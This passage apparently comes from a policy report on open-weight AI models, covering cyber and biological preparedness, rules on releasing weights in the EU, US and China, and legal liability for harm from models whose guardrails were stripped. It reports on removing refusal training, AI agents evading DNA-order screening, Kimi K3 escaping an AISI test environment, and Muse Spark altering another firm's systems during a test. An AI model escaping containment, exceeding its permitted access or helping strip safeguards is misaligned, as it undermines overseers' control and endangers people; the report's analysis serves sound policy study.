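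The problem is worst in open-source software, where anyone can read the code and volunteers often maintain it. By 22 May Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. Some maintainers asked the company to slow down. They were already receiving many worthless reports written by AI, and each serious flaw took two weeks on average to patch. Companies using another Anthropic tool on their own code patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, because they did not have to wait for a volunteer.

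Later counts of open-source repairs disagree. The security company VulnCheck reports in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) that by early November, Anthropic had listed 37,966 findings and marked only 217 as fixed. VulnCheck also reports that the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports. Three weeks after VulnCheck's count, Anthropic's own figures showed 629 confirmed patches for 5,087 flaws, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). The totals differ so much that they must cover different sets of findings. Schneier had already complained in June, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026), that Anthropic published too little detail for outsiders to check its figures.

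Even by Anthropic's more favourable count, maintainers patched roughly 79 flaws a month over about eight months. At that rate, patching the remaining 4,458 would take more than four years. To patch all 5,087 within six months, they would have had to work almost eleven times as fast.

Many of these flaws may never matter, however. VulnCheck traced 442 officially catalogued flaws to Anthropic and found that attackers had used only two. Most may be hard to exploit, or attackers may not have got to them yet. Defenders can also fix the most dangerous flaws first, so the share they have fixed understates their progress.

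### Months to prepare, then days to respond

The buffer for cyberattacks is short. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that leading open-weight models trail the frontier by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 through most of 2025. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) judged in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that an open-weight model with abilities like those of Mythos Preview arrived about five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but their estimate falls within AISI's range.

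| What happens | How long it takes |
|---|---|
| Open-weight models match closed ones in cyber skills | 4–7 months |
| Finders wait before publishing an unpatched flaw | 90 days by convention |
| Maintainers patch a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview | 2 weeks on average |
| Firefox and Chrome ship regular updates | every week |
| GLM-5.3 turns a published Firefox fix into a working attack | 12–48 hours |

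Fixing a single flaw takes about two months, well within the time guardrails buy. Writing the patch takes two weeks, and users take another 45 days to install it. Longer delays come from the number of flaws and from equipment that is hard to update. The programmer jyn, in *a year to fix security*, also considers getting fixes onto people's machines the hard part.

After the lag ends, defenders face a different problem, because a published fix shows attackers where the flaw was. The time between a fix's publication and its arrival on users' machines is called the patch gap. The $1,000 Firefox attacks that GLM-5.3 built in Epoch AI's experiment relied on this gap. The model had up to 48 hours for each release, and its fastest attempt took 12 (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026, *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*).

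The first attack would cost more than $1,000. Ament and colleagues spent over $100,000 in total on Firefox, including on preliminary tests and building a realistic environment. The attacks on the newest versions also depended on a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla fixed on 27 October. The team spent a similar amount on Chrome without producing a successful attack.

Closed models had already made the patch gap dangerous. In an Anthropic experiment, Mythos Preview built its first attack within an hour of a fix's publication, 18 days before users could get the corrected Firefox, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic study shows AI needs hours not weeks to build exploits*. Anthropic reports that the model also built eight complete attacks from 21 Windows patches, even though Windows' code is private.

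Weekly updates shorten the time between publishing a fix and shipping it, but attackers can still exploit what remains. If Mozilla publishes a fix just after one release and ships it in the next, an attacker who needs two days to turn the fix into an attack has five days left to use it. Mozilla also tries to make fixes less revealing. Thomas's *Firefox : pourquoi Mozilla veut éviter de publier certains correctifs en même temps* describes its plan to stagger fixes for different layers of the browser's defences, so that an attacker who needs a flaw in each layer gets fewer hints at once. Mozilla also keeps some tests private until the update ships, because they can reveal how to trigger the flaw.

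### Preparing for biological attacks

AI models can help write software patches, but protecting people from a virus takes other measures. Toner suggests checking orders for dangerous materials, developing vaccines and antivirals that work against many pathogens, stockpiling protective equipment, and improving disease monitoring. She says she is not an expert and offers these only as examples.

Checks on DNA orders act at the stage of use, where they could stop someone who has good instructions from a model but still needs the material. Suppliers that screen laboratories' orders for custom-made DNA compare each sequence with those of known dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. They can update their screening software quickly, and they will have to, since AI agents have already outperformed the median expert at evading such checks.

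A supplier that doesn't screen can undo much of this work, so it matters whether the law requires screening. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI included screening rules, but they covered only purchases made with federal research money, so other buyers could use any supplier. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and that May he told officials to revise or replace the screening framework written under it.

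Other biological defences probably take longer than the lag. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the virus that causes Covid-19 in January 2020, and Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine that December. That was extraordinarily fast, and it drew on years of earlier research. Making enough doses for most of the world took longer still. A government that began work on a vaccine only after a dangerous open-weight model appeared would be too late, and it might not know which pathogen to prepare for.

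Stockpiling masks and cleaning indoor air do not require that knowledge. Good masks block many airborne germs, and ventilation, filters and ultraviolet lamps can remove or disable them indoors. Governments can buy masks in advance. In early 2020, many tried to buy them at the same time and ran short. Refitting schools, offices and hospitals would probably take years. These measures would also protect people from natural outbreaks, so the money would not be wasted if AI added little to the danger.

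For biology, then, most of the buffer has to come from early warning, which has arguably been available since Toner's April 2025 piece. Downloadable models have since beaten expert reference scores on biology tests, though the main laboratory trial found no clear benefit for novices. Any time left depends largely on how long the practical work stays difficult.

### What if the buffer is too short?

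Faster algorithmic progress would shorten the buffer, though less than one might expect. Suppose it ends when a $10 million training run can match one that cost $100 million. With chips improving 1.49 times a year and methods *a* times, that takes

ln 10 / ln(1.49 × *a*) years.

This is about 18 months if *a* is 3, 13 months if *a* is 6 and 9 months if *a* is 16. Doubling the rate of progress from 3 to 6 cuts the buffer by about a third. But this calculation assumes that followers must train a comparable model themselves. If someone discovered a technique that suddenly made models already in circulation much better at hacking, as Toner warns might happen, defenders would have no buffer.

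She concedes that adaptation may fail if progress is very fast and several dangers arrive together. Defenders would also have better models, and models already help organisations that can repair their own software quickly. They help less where people must test a change for months or rebuild something physical.

There is no good defence to prepare against some harms, such as sexual images made from someone's photographs. Punishing offenders and taking down known images reduce the harm but don't end it. In such cases, most of the value of a delay is that the harm starts later.

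People may also waste the time, since few are required to use it. Decades passed between the discovery that smoking was deadly and serious measures against it, and Bernardi and colleagues expect similar obstacles with AI. The public may not understand the danger, institutions may lack money or skill, and countries may fail to cooperate. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while selected security partners used the model. Nobody forced Z.ai to do this, or Anthropic to offer early access, so their next models may come with less warning.

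Publication deadlines put some pressure on software makers to fix flaws. From January 2027, Anthropic will give them 30 days instead of 90 before it publishes a serious flaw, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*. Google's security researchers will move to 30 days in 2028. Anthropic argues that other models are increasingly likely to find the same flaws, so secrecy protects users for less time than it used to. Deadlines work on companies that have staff to assign and a reputation to protect, but they don't give volunteers more time to write a patch. If the patch is late, publishing the flaw helps attackers.

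## Can governments control the release of weights?

Z.ai chose to give defenders two weeks with GLM-5.3 before publishing the weights. A government could require such a delay, or make publication depend on tests or a licence. The European Union, the United States and China all have laws or proposals relevant to releasing weights, though none bans open-weight models in general.

### Where a rule can take hold

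Governments can intervene earliest at the training stage, by restricting who gets the thousands of specialised chips that a large run needs. *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) reports that since 19 November 2026 the US Commerce Department has required licences for some shipments to overseas data centres that supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in countries including China. Such rules don't affect models that already exist, and removing a model's guardrails takes too little computation for anyone to notice. A fixed threshold for training computation also covers less each year. If training methods become three times as efficient each year, a capability that takes 10²⁶ calculations today will take about 4 × 10²⁴ in three years.

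Rules on releasing weights are most effective before the release, because the company is known and nobody outside it has a copy yet. But a government gets this chance only once per model, and only with companies it has power over.

After weights are published, governments could try to control them through the websites that host them and the companies that rent out computers. In *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, the technology policy scholar MacCarthy (2026) argues that the government should ban models that fail a safety review. He quotes the journalist Tony Peng's objection that weights spread around the world in minutes, so an American ban would stop only law-abiding users. MacCarthy replies that criminals would still have to get the weights from a site like Hugging Face or run them on servers from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and American law can reach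 all of these companies. He adds that governments ban guns and child abuse images even though some people ignore the bans.

His reply works better for large models than for small ones. A model with 35 billion weights, compressed to half a byte each, fills 17.5 gigabytes. Anyone with a copy can send it over an ordinary 100-megabit connection in under 25 minutes, and the recipient can run it on a gaming graphics card. Removing the model from Hugging Face would deter casual users, who may be numerous, but not someone who knows where else to look. Gun bans also have an advantage over software bans, because nobody can copy a gun for free.

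Kimi K2 takes 11 hours to send over the same connection, and most people would have to rent computers to run it. Cloud companies could check who their customers are and refuse to run banned models, but they would have to inspect what customers run to enforce this. The best open-weight models trail the frontier by about 4 to 10 months, and models that fit on a gaming card trail it by up to a year. Even if every cloud company in the world complied, people would therefore wait at most about eight months longer for a capability, until a model that fits on a gaming card had it.

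Governments can still regulate how people use models after the weights have spread. Laws against hacking and making weapons apply whichever model a criminal uses. But if someone uses a model at home, the police may learn of it only when that person orders materials or attacks someone.

### The European Union's one-third rule

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models, including frontier language models, since August 2025. A developer that publishes a model's weights under a free and open licence, along with information about the model's design and use, does not have to prepare technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data.

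This exemption does not cover a model that poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once training has taken more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must then test the model, assess and reduce serious risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents, whether or not it publishes the weights. The threshold may already be too high. A training run the size of Kimi K2.5's costs about $10 million by the earlier estimate. At $2 per chip-hour, that buys 6 or 7 × 10²⁴ calculations, which is below the threshold, yet Kimi K2.5 scored almost as high as GPT-5 on Epoch AI's general index. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if it judges the model capable enough.

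Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and to fine developers that refuse. A recall can take a closed model out of use, but it can't remove copies of an open-weight model from private computers.

The Act's duties can also pass to someone who modifies a model. Under guidelines that the Commission issued in July 2025, a modifier counts as the provider of a new model if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. If *F* is the original computation and *M* the computation for the modification, the condition is

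*M* > *F*/3.

The *Deep Ignorance* experiments indicate how far this is from the cost of tampering. Training each model took about 2.3 × 10²² calculations, so the limit would be about 7.7 × 10²¹. The longest attacks processed about 300 million tokens. At six calculations per weight per token, that comes to

6 × 6.9 billion × 300 million ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁹,

or about a 600th of the limit. These models are too small for the Act's duties to matter much, but the ratio is instructive, because the attacks were an unusually laborious kind of tampering. Removing ordinary refusals takes far less. For a model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ calculations, someone could spend about $9 million on computation before becoming a provider, whereas the Financial Times stripped Llama 3.3 in minutes.

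The one-third rule therefore exempts almost everyone who removes a model's guardrails. To cover the attacks in *Deep Ignorance*, the fraction would have to be below one in 1,800, and the rule would then also cover many people who fine-tune models for harmless reasons. A rule against removing guardrails, regardless of how much computation is used, would fit the problem better. It could be enforced against people who publish stripped models under their own names, but rarely against private users.

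The original developer has the more useful duty, which is to assess the model's risks. If regulators insist that this assessment include copies with the guardrails removed, the Act can affect the decision to publish the weights, while regulation can still make a difference.

### American tests for closed models

In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule that restricted exports of some closed models' weights. *The Open Weight Paradox* points out that the rule excluded models whose weights were public. A company could therefore exempt a model from the controls by publishing its weights. The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025.

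In June 2026, President Trump signed an order that created a voluntary programme for testing advanced models before release. On 4 August, his advisers told developers that the programme would not cover open-weight models, according to The Business Times' *Trump advisers tell AI firms open-weight models will not be put through*. The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* reports that the exemption includes Chinese models. The government has not published the rules, so both accounts rely on unnamed people familiar with them. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) adds that exempt models might face review later if their capabilities increase sharply.

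The government tests models that developers can still monitor, repair and withdraw, but not those that nobody can recall, which is odd if the aim is to preserve guardrails. Its strongest action so far, the order that led Anthropic to shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5, also concerned closed models. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the order legally novel because the Commerce Department treated access to a model on a company's servers as an export. This reasoning probably wouldn't help control published weights, since American export rules generally don't cover information that is already public. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, thinks export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints.

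Several proposals in Congress would go further:

| Proposal | What it would do | Effect on weights already published |
|---|---|---|
| House "kill switch" bill, July | Let the government shut down or restrict risky models | Could reach hosted versions but not private copies |
| Senate draft, September | Impose a duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws | Little, unless it also covers hosting |
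| Open-source bill, September | Promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones | Might change which models people choose |
| FRONTIER Act, revised outline of 19 November | Set a federal minimum for safeguards, generally leaving stricter state laws in force | Little, since it concerns developers |

*House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026), *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) and *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (The Star, 2026) describe the first three, and Kasanmascheff describes the fourth. The House has also passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the Commerce Department require licences for remote use of certain chips.

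*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, with majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Both parties support some compulsory rules for the most advanced models, but the law firm Crowell & Moring considers the scope and timing uncertain because Trump remains president (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). His national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, said in August that a regulatory regime would be obsolete within 48 hours.

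### Are weights speech?

A law that required a licence to publish weights would also face a challenge under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. American courts are especially suspicious of rules that require permission to publish.

The closest precedents concern encryption software in the 1990s, when the US government required licences to export it. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, sued because he wanted to publish an encryption program. In 1999 a federal appeals court held that the program's source code was speech and that the licensing scheme was unconstitutional. The court later withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government loosened its rules and the rehearing never took place. Another appeals court ruled in 2000 that source code is protected speech because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

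Weights are harder to classify. Nobody writes them line by line or can read them like a program, although researchers study them and publish what they learn. Courts also allow some limits on code because of what it does. In 2001 an appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. A government could argue that weights resemble that program, since most people who download them want to run them.

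Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the question open and recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system regardless. The Supreme Court set a standard for such protections in a 1965 film censorship case, which requires the censor to decide quickly, go to court promptly if it wants to block something, and prove its case there. The June order to Anthropic would be a poor model for a licensing system because it came as an unpublished letter and took effect at once.

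Restrictions on renting out computers would probably be easier to defend, because they limit a commercial service and leave people free to publish.

### China's Announcement 48

On 16 October 2026, two Chinese ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's list of export controls, 23 of them in AI. Announcement 48 would ban exports of certain tools that write malicious code and can attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. Developers would also need a licence to export the weights, source code and other core technology of a large model that crosses any one of three thresholds. The newsletter ChinaTalk (2026) worked out which released models would qualify:

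| Threshold | Chinese models above it in October 2026 | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ calculations in training | None (the largest took about 2 × 10²⁵) | Misses capable models trained with less |
| Two trillion weights | Four, including Kimi K3 and ERNIE 5.0 | A developer can stay just below it |
| Global top ten in public rankings | Depends on the ranking | Rankings disagree, and the draft doesn't name one |

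The last of these could cover the most models, because a model might qualify by ranking in the top ten for a narrow skill, for training efficiency or even for how often people use it.

These controls would leave developers wide scope to release models openly. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) explains that AI technology already in the public domain would be exempt, and that developers who want to publish restricted technology could get automatic authorisation, which China's commerce ministry describes as approval more or less upon filing. Foreigners could also use a restricted model through its developer's service without an export licence, but installing it on servers abroad would require one. The proposal would therefore give the government a record of each release and a chance to object beforehand, but the controls would no longer apply once the weights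 were public.

One part took effect immediately and lasts until the ministries finish revising the list. Companies must register before exporting any of the 40 technologies, and each exporter decides for itself whether its technology is on the list. The registration form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk suspects is meant to cover open releases. ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the list that included such a register. Within a week, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and completed open releases and overseas licensing, according to a state media account cited in ITHome's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*.

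The consultation closed on 15 November, but the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer still described the changes as a proposal on 3 December in *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026). The state-run Global Times had defended them as routine in *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* (2026) and promised that most AI technology would remain free to export. The weaker cyber skills of several new Chinese models suggest that companies had already begun to adjust. In early November, China's economic planning agency also said it was speeding up safety standards for AI developers, according to Ding and Anderson.

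The columnist Thorbecke, in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, reads the draft as a sign that Beijing can stop the release of open models, though it has chosen not to. That weakens the common objection that American limits are pointless because China will publish anyway. The objection would be much weaker if China began to block some releases.

### The case for limits

The best argument for limits is that a developer cannot take back a model's weights once people have copied them. If the developer waits a month and finds nothing wrong, users lose a month's benefit, but if someone discovers a serious danger after release, the danger lasts as long as people keep copies.

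Suppose, with invented numbers, that delaying a release by a month costs users $10 million, and that tests during that month have a 1% chance of revealing a danger that would cause $5 billion of harm. Waiting then saves 0.01 × $5 billion = $50 million on average, five times what it costs. But if people could do nine-tenths of that harm with models already available, waiting would save only $5 million, and the developer should publish. The argument supports delaying models that are clearly ahead of other open-weight ones, but it is much weaker for the rest.

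Events also give it some support. Ding and Anderson cite researchers at the security company CrowdStrike who say hackers used DeepSeek's model to attack organisations in 14 countries. Kimi K3 got out of a test environment run by AISI, though it did not attack anyone. MacCarthy mentions that Meta's closed Muse Spark 1.1 altered another company's systems during a security test, and that Meta plans to publish the weights of version 1.2. He doesn't think publishing the weights is a reason to test the new model less strictly.

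MacCarthy is less convincing when he dismisses the objection that guardrails on open-weight models are easy to remove. He argues that people can also remove them from closed models through distillation or fine-tuning, but both usually take more work than downloading a copy with the guardrails already removed, and fine-tuning a closed model needs the developer's cooperation. A better reason to require guardrails on open-weight models is that many users will never remove them.

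### The case against limits

Open weights let outsiders study a model directly. Nearly all the research on tampering and data filtering described earlier depended on weights that the researchers could change. Open weights also let hospitals, governments and companies use a model while keeping sensitive data on their own machines.

Competition is the argument that matters most to businesses. American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones, according to a congressional report described in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026). The report did not calculate the cost to companies of running open-weight models themselves. Flexibility also attracts companies to open-weight models. Anysphere built its own coding model on Kimi K2.5, and Airbnb told Congress that closed models offered "limited flexibility".

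Guardrails on closed models can also block defenders. When AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, its staff tried to use leading closed models to help analyse the attack, but the guardrails blocked their requests. They finished the work with GLM-5.2 on their own servers. Tiered access is meant to prevent this, but an organisation under attack may not have time to apply.

Many people also fear relying on a few American companies and on the US government, which can give those companies orders. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that after the order to Anthropic, President Macron of France warned that the United States could "turn off the switch" from one day to the next. An open-weight model keeps working whatever its developer or any government decides.

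American limits on open weights could also push users toward Chinese models. Just Security, an online law journal, published an argument that shutting down American open-weight development would do this without slowing Chinese progress. In August, 60% of American requests on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to various models, already went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. A further shift could mean more use of models with weaker guardrails. In a 2025 US government test, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests that used common jailbreaks, compared with 8% for the American models tested, according to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*.

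Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations warned against broad restrictions in a July 2026 letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. Lawfare describes it as a response to talk in Washington of sanctions and of making companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Many of the signatories have money at stake. Nvidia, for instance, sells more chips when more companies run their own models.

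Closed developers also have money at stake, since restrictions on free models would limit their competition. Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI, has called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist" because they discourage investment in better ones. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Open Models, Closed Minds* replies that free models will hurt that investment only if customers decide the best closed models aren't worth their price. This reply addresses lost revenue but not the risk of pathogens or cyberattacks. Closed developers may be right about those dangers even though they would profit from restrictions.

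### Conditions instead of a ban

Most serious proposals fall between a ban and unrestricted release. Özcan and colleagues reject a simple choice between open and closed, and another article in Just Security favors deciding model by model over blanket export controls. It says such controls would end open access by forcing developers to identify every user, and would do little about domestic misuse. DeepSeek's policy already sets different conditions for different levels of risk.

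Leading American developers want an exemption from competition law so that they can cooperate against theft and distillation. The Manhattan Institute proposes that Congress grant it to those that commit to publishing capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, with each model passing an independent risk evaluation before release. This would give customers an alternative to Chinese models.

The institute admits that the range of suitable models is narrow. A suitable model would have to be good enough to beat Chinese models, safe enough to publish and of little use to rivals who want to copy the developer's best work. The schedule also conflicts with the evaluation, because a developer about to miss a deadline will press the evaluators to pass its model. The evaluators would also have to test copies with the guardrails removed.

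In a staged release, a developer first offers the model only through its own service, gives security teams early access, and publishes the weights later. During the first stage, the developer can see how people try to misuse the model and can still respond. This stage can't show everything people will do once they have the weights, so testers have to study tampering separately.

The length of the delay matters as much as the order of the stages. Trump's June order lets the government examine some closed models for up to 30 days before release. A 30-day delay in releasing weights would be about half the time it takes to fix a single software flaw and get the fix to users. Six months would help defenders far more, but by then a rival's model might have made the delayed one obsolete. MacCarthy therefore wants the United States to require any model sold there to comply with American safety rules,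 and to negotiate similar controls with China.

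## Who is liable when an unguarded model does harm?

Liability applies after someone is hurt, when a court makes someone pay, whereas rules on publishing weights apply beforehand. Still, a developer that expects to pay may be more careful about what it publishes. With an open-weight model, it is often unclear who would have to pay.

In an invented case, a company publishes the weights of a capable model with ordinary refusal training. A stranger, called the modifier here, uses a free program to remove the refusals and uploads the result to a model-sharing site under a false name. An attacker downloads it and uses it to break into a hospital's network. Monitors fail, a patient suffers brain damage, and the hospital loses millions of dollars.

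The attacker committed a crime and is liable to both victims, but he may have no money, and the police may never find him. The patient's lawyers will therefore consider suing the company, the modifier and the site.

### The developer's duty to a stranger

To win a negligence claim in England, the patient must show that the defendant owed her a duty of care, failed to meet the standard of care, and so caused a sufficiently foreseeable loss, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *AI liability*. American courts require much the same.

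It is hard to show that the company owed the patient a duty of care, because it had no dealings with the patient and did not attack anyone. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a legal body backed by the Ministry of Justice, published a statement on how English law treats unintended harm from AI. The taskforce thought a court might hold a developer responsible for creating a "source of danger" if it released a model without suitable safeguards, knowing what harm misuse could do. It expected such cases to be rare, especially for general-purpose models, and compared developers to knife makers, who know that some knives will be used in violent crimes. The law firm A&O Shearman doubts the comparison, because misuse of a model could hurt far more people.

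Published summaries differ on how firmly the Taskforce ruled out liability for other people's misuse. According to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified*, misuse by an independent bad actor breaks the chain of causation, so the developer is not liable. Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms* mentions two exceptions: AI that was obviously dangerous and misuse that the defendant should have prevented. The patient would have to rely on one of these exceptions. The Taskforce's statement is not law, but English judges have adopted its earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts.

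American courts often hold that someone else's crime does not excuse a careless defendant if the risk of that crime is what made the conduct careless. A landlord who ignores a broken front door lock may have to compensate a tenant whom an intruder attacks. But the landlord has a relationship with the tenant. In 2001 New York's highest court declined to impose on gun makers a duty to people shot with illegally obtained handguns, partly because the makers were so remote from the shootings. An AI company would also argue that it was too remote from the harm.

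### What a careful developer would have done

If the company owed the patient a duty, she must also show that it was careless. In American law, the company cannot fully defend itself by showing that other open-weight developers also rely on refusal training that people can easily remove. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1932 case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Few tugboats carried one, but the court still found a breach of duty because a radio cost little compared with the cargo lost without it. Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary standards, such as the US government's framework for managing AI risks, can also help a court decide what was reasonable.

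The judge in the tugboat case, Learned Hand, later put the comparison into a formula. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

*B* < *P* × *L*,

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *L* the size of the loss, and *P* the amount by which the precaution would have lowered the chance of that loss. Running the data filter in *Deep Ignorance* took 0.83% as much computation as training the model, so a similar filter for a $10 million model would cost about $83,000. Suppose it lowered the chance of a $1 billion disaster by one in 10,000. It would save $100,000 on average, and leaving it out would be negligent. If it lowered the chance by only one in 100,000, it would save $10,000, and a reasonable company could do without it.

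But that filter removed biology material, and the patient's injury came from a cyberattack. Filtering may not work for hacking skills, and no other defence against tampering has proved reliable, so keeping the weights private may be the only precaution the patient can name that would have worked. A court would then have to weigh all the benefits of publishing the model against its share of the risk, and judges may be reluctant to do that in a case about one injury.

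### The modifier and the website

The patient has a better argument that the modifier was careless. He deliberately removed the guardrails and offered the result to strangers, and he would have lost nothing by not publishing it. He is the defendant most likely to have created a "source of danger" by releasing a model without suitable safeguards. He could still say that he made the model for security testers and never meant anyone to attack a hospital, and the Taskforce's doubts about liability for other people's crimes apply to him too.

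A site that hosts a stripped model, one whose guardrails have been removed, did not make the model, and the law often protects companies that host what others post. In the European Union, a host is broadly protected if it does not know about illegal material and removes it promptly once it does. Since a stripped model is generally not illegal, a complaint that a model lacks guardrails may not oblige the site to do anything. In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act shields websites from most claims over content that others provide, but it is uncertain whether this covers a file that people run rather than read. A site that advertised stripped models or sold access to them would find it harder to claim to be a neutral host.

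### Would the attack have happened anyway?

The patient must usually prove that she would not have been injured "but for" the defendant's carelessness. The argument's fourth premise is relevant here, because if the company had never published its model, the attacker could have downloaded another.

In a civil case, the patient has to show that the developer's model more likely than not made a difference. If there was a 60% chance that the attacker would have found another adequate model, she loses. With ten equally capable unguarded models available, each developer could argue that the attacker would have used one of the other nine, and none would be liable even though together they made the attack possible. Holding any one developer liable therefore gets harder as unguarded models spread.

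The patient has a much stronger case if the company's model was clearly more capable than every other open-weight model at the time of the attack, because the attacker then had no substitute, perhaps for several months.

She also needs evidence, and nobody may know which model the attacker used unless the police seize his computer. Experts could run the same requests through the guarded model, the stripped copy and rival models to compare the help each gives. Courts occasionally relax the rule when proof is impossible. A&O Shearman describes the *Fairchild* case of 2002, in which Britain's highest court accepted proof that a defendant's breach had materially increased the risk of injury, because scientists could not prove more. English courts have not extended this approach beyond personal injury, which covers the patient's claim but not the hospital's financial one.

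No court appears to have ruled on harm done with an open-weight model whose guardrails had been removed. The nearest American decisions concern companies' own chatbots. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother's lawsuit against Character.AI over her son's suicide to proceed, and treated the company's app as a product for claims about its design. Unlike the developer of an open-weight model, Character.AI still controlled the model and the service around it.

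### Does easy removal help the developer or hurt it?

Everyone in the industry knows that a model's refusals can be removed in minutes, so the patient will argue that the company foresaw what happened. The company will respond that it released a guarded model and someone else made it dangerous. American product liability cases about factory and kitchen machines support both arguments.

The company's best precedent comes from New York. An employer cut a hole in the safety gate that kept workers' hands out of the moving parts of a plastic-moulding machine, and a worker's hand later went through the hole and was injured. In 1980 the state's highest court held that the manufacturer was not responsible for a substantial alteration that destroyed a key safety feature, even if it was foreseeable. On this view, it would not matter that people often strip the guardrails from models.

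Six years later, the same court let a claim proceed over a forklift whose overhead guard was missing, because there was evidence that the manufacturer had designed the guard to come off. An open-weight model resembles both machines. Its developer does not want people to remove the refusals, but publishes the weights so that people can change the model, and may advertise how easy that is. Courts in some other states, including New Jersey, have been more willing to hold manufacturers liable for foreseeable alterations.

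In a third New York case, from 1998, a teenager lost his hand in a meat grinder after his employer removed the guard. The court held that a manufacturer might still have to warn users about the danger of removing a guard, even if it was not liable for the design. Such a warning helps workers who don't know that a machine has become dangerous, but the attacker needed none. A warning to hospitals that a new model could attack their software, like those Z.ai gave before it released GLM-5.3, would have been more useful to the patient.

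All these were workplace accidents. A judge may be less willing to blame a manufacturer when someone removes a guard to hurt people.

### Europe's new rules on defective products

In product liability, the patient must show that a product was defective and that the defect injured her, but not that anyone was careless. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) extends this kind of liability to software, including AI systems. It covers products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. The *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) made that start date one day earlier than in the original text.

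A court would probably treat a usable model as a product, because the Directive covers software however the developer supplies it. A developer might still argue that the weights are only information, since a file of weights does nothing until a program runs it, and the Directive excludes information and "the mere source code of software".

The Directive also excludes free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. This protects most hobbyists and universities. Offering a free download does not by itself qualify a company for the exclusion, because giving software away can still be part of a business. A company that gives away weights to win customers for its paid service is therefore probably subject to the Directive. Some open-weight licences also restrict what users may do, so models released under them may not count as free and open-source software.

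A product is defective if it is less safe than the public is entitled to expect, given how people will foreseeably use it. Foreseeable use can include some misuse, but the Directive's examples are children and operators who lose concentration, not people who remove a safety feature to attack a hospital. The patient's best argument is that a guardrail anyone can remove in ten minutes is like a security hole, which can be a defect under the Directive. If the court agreed, the attacker's crime would not reduce the company's liability, because the Directive does not let a manufacturer pay less when a third party helped cause the damage.

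The company would argue that the model became defective only after someone altered it. The Directive generally allows this defence, but not for software that is still under the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer keeps control if it can still supply updates, or if it authorises or consents to other people's modifications. A developer that keeps its weights private can always update its model, so it stays responsible for defects that appear later. A developer that publishes its weights may escape that responsibility because it cannot repair the copies, even though this is what makes publication risky.

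The licence could change this result, because many open-weight licences expressly allow anyone to modify the model, and a court might regard that as consent. A company could protect itself by forbidding the removal of guardrails in its licence, though the ban would do little to stop people from removing them.

### When the modifier becomes the manufacturer

Under the European Union directive, someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then puts it on the market counts as the manufacturer of the modified product. There are two obstacles to holding the modifier in our case liable under this rule, even though stripping a model's guardrails might seem an obvious example of such a modification.

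The rule applies only to someone who supplies the model commercially, so it would cover a company that sells access to a model stripped of its guardrails, but probably not someone who uploads one for free.

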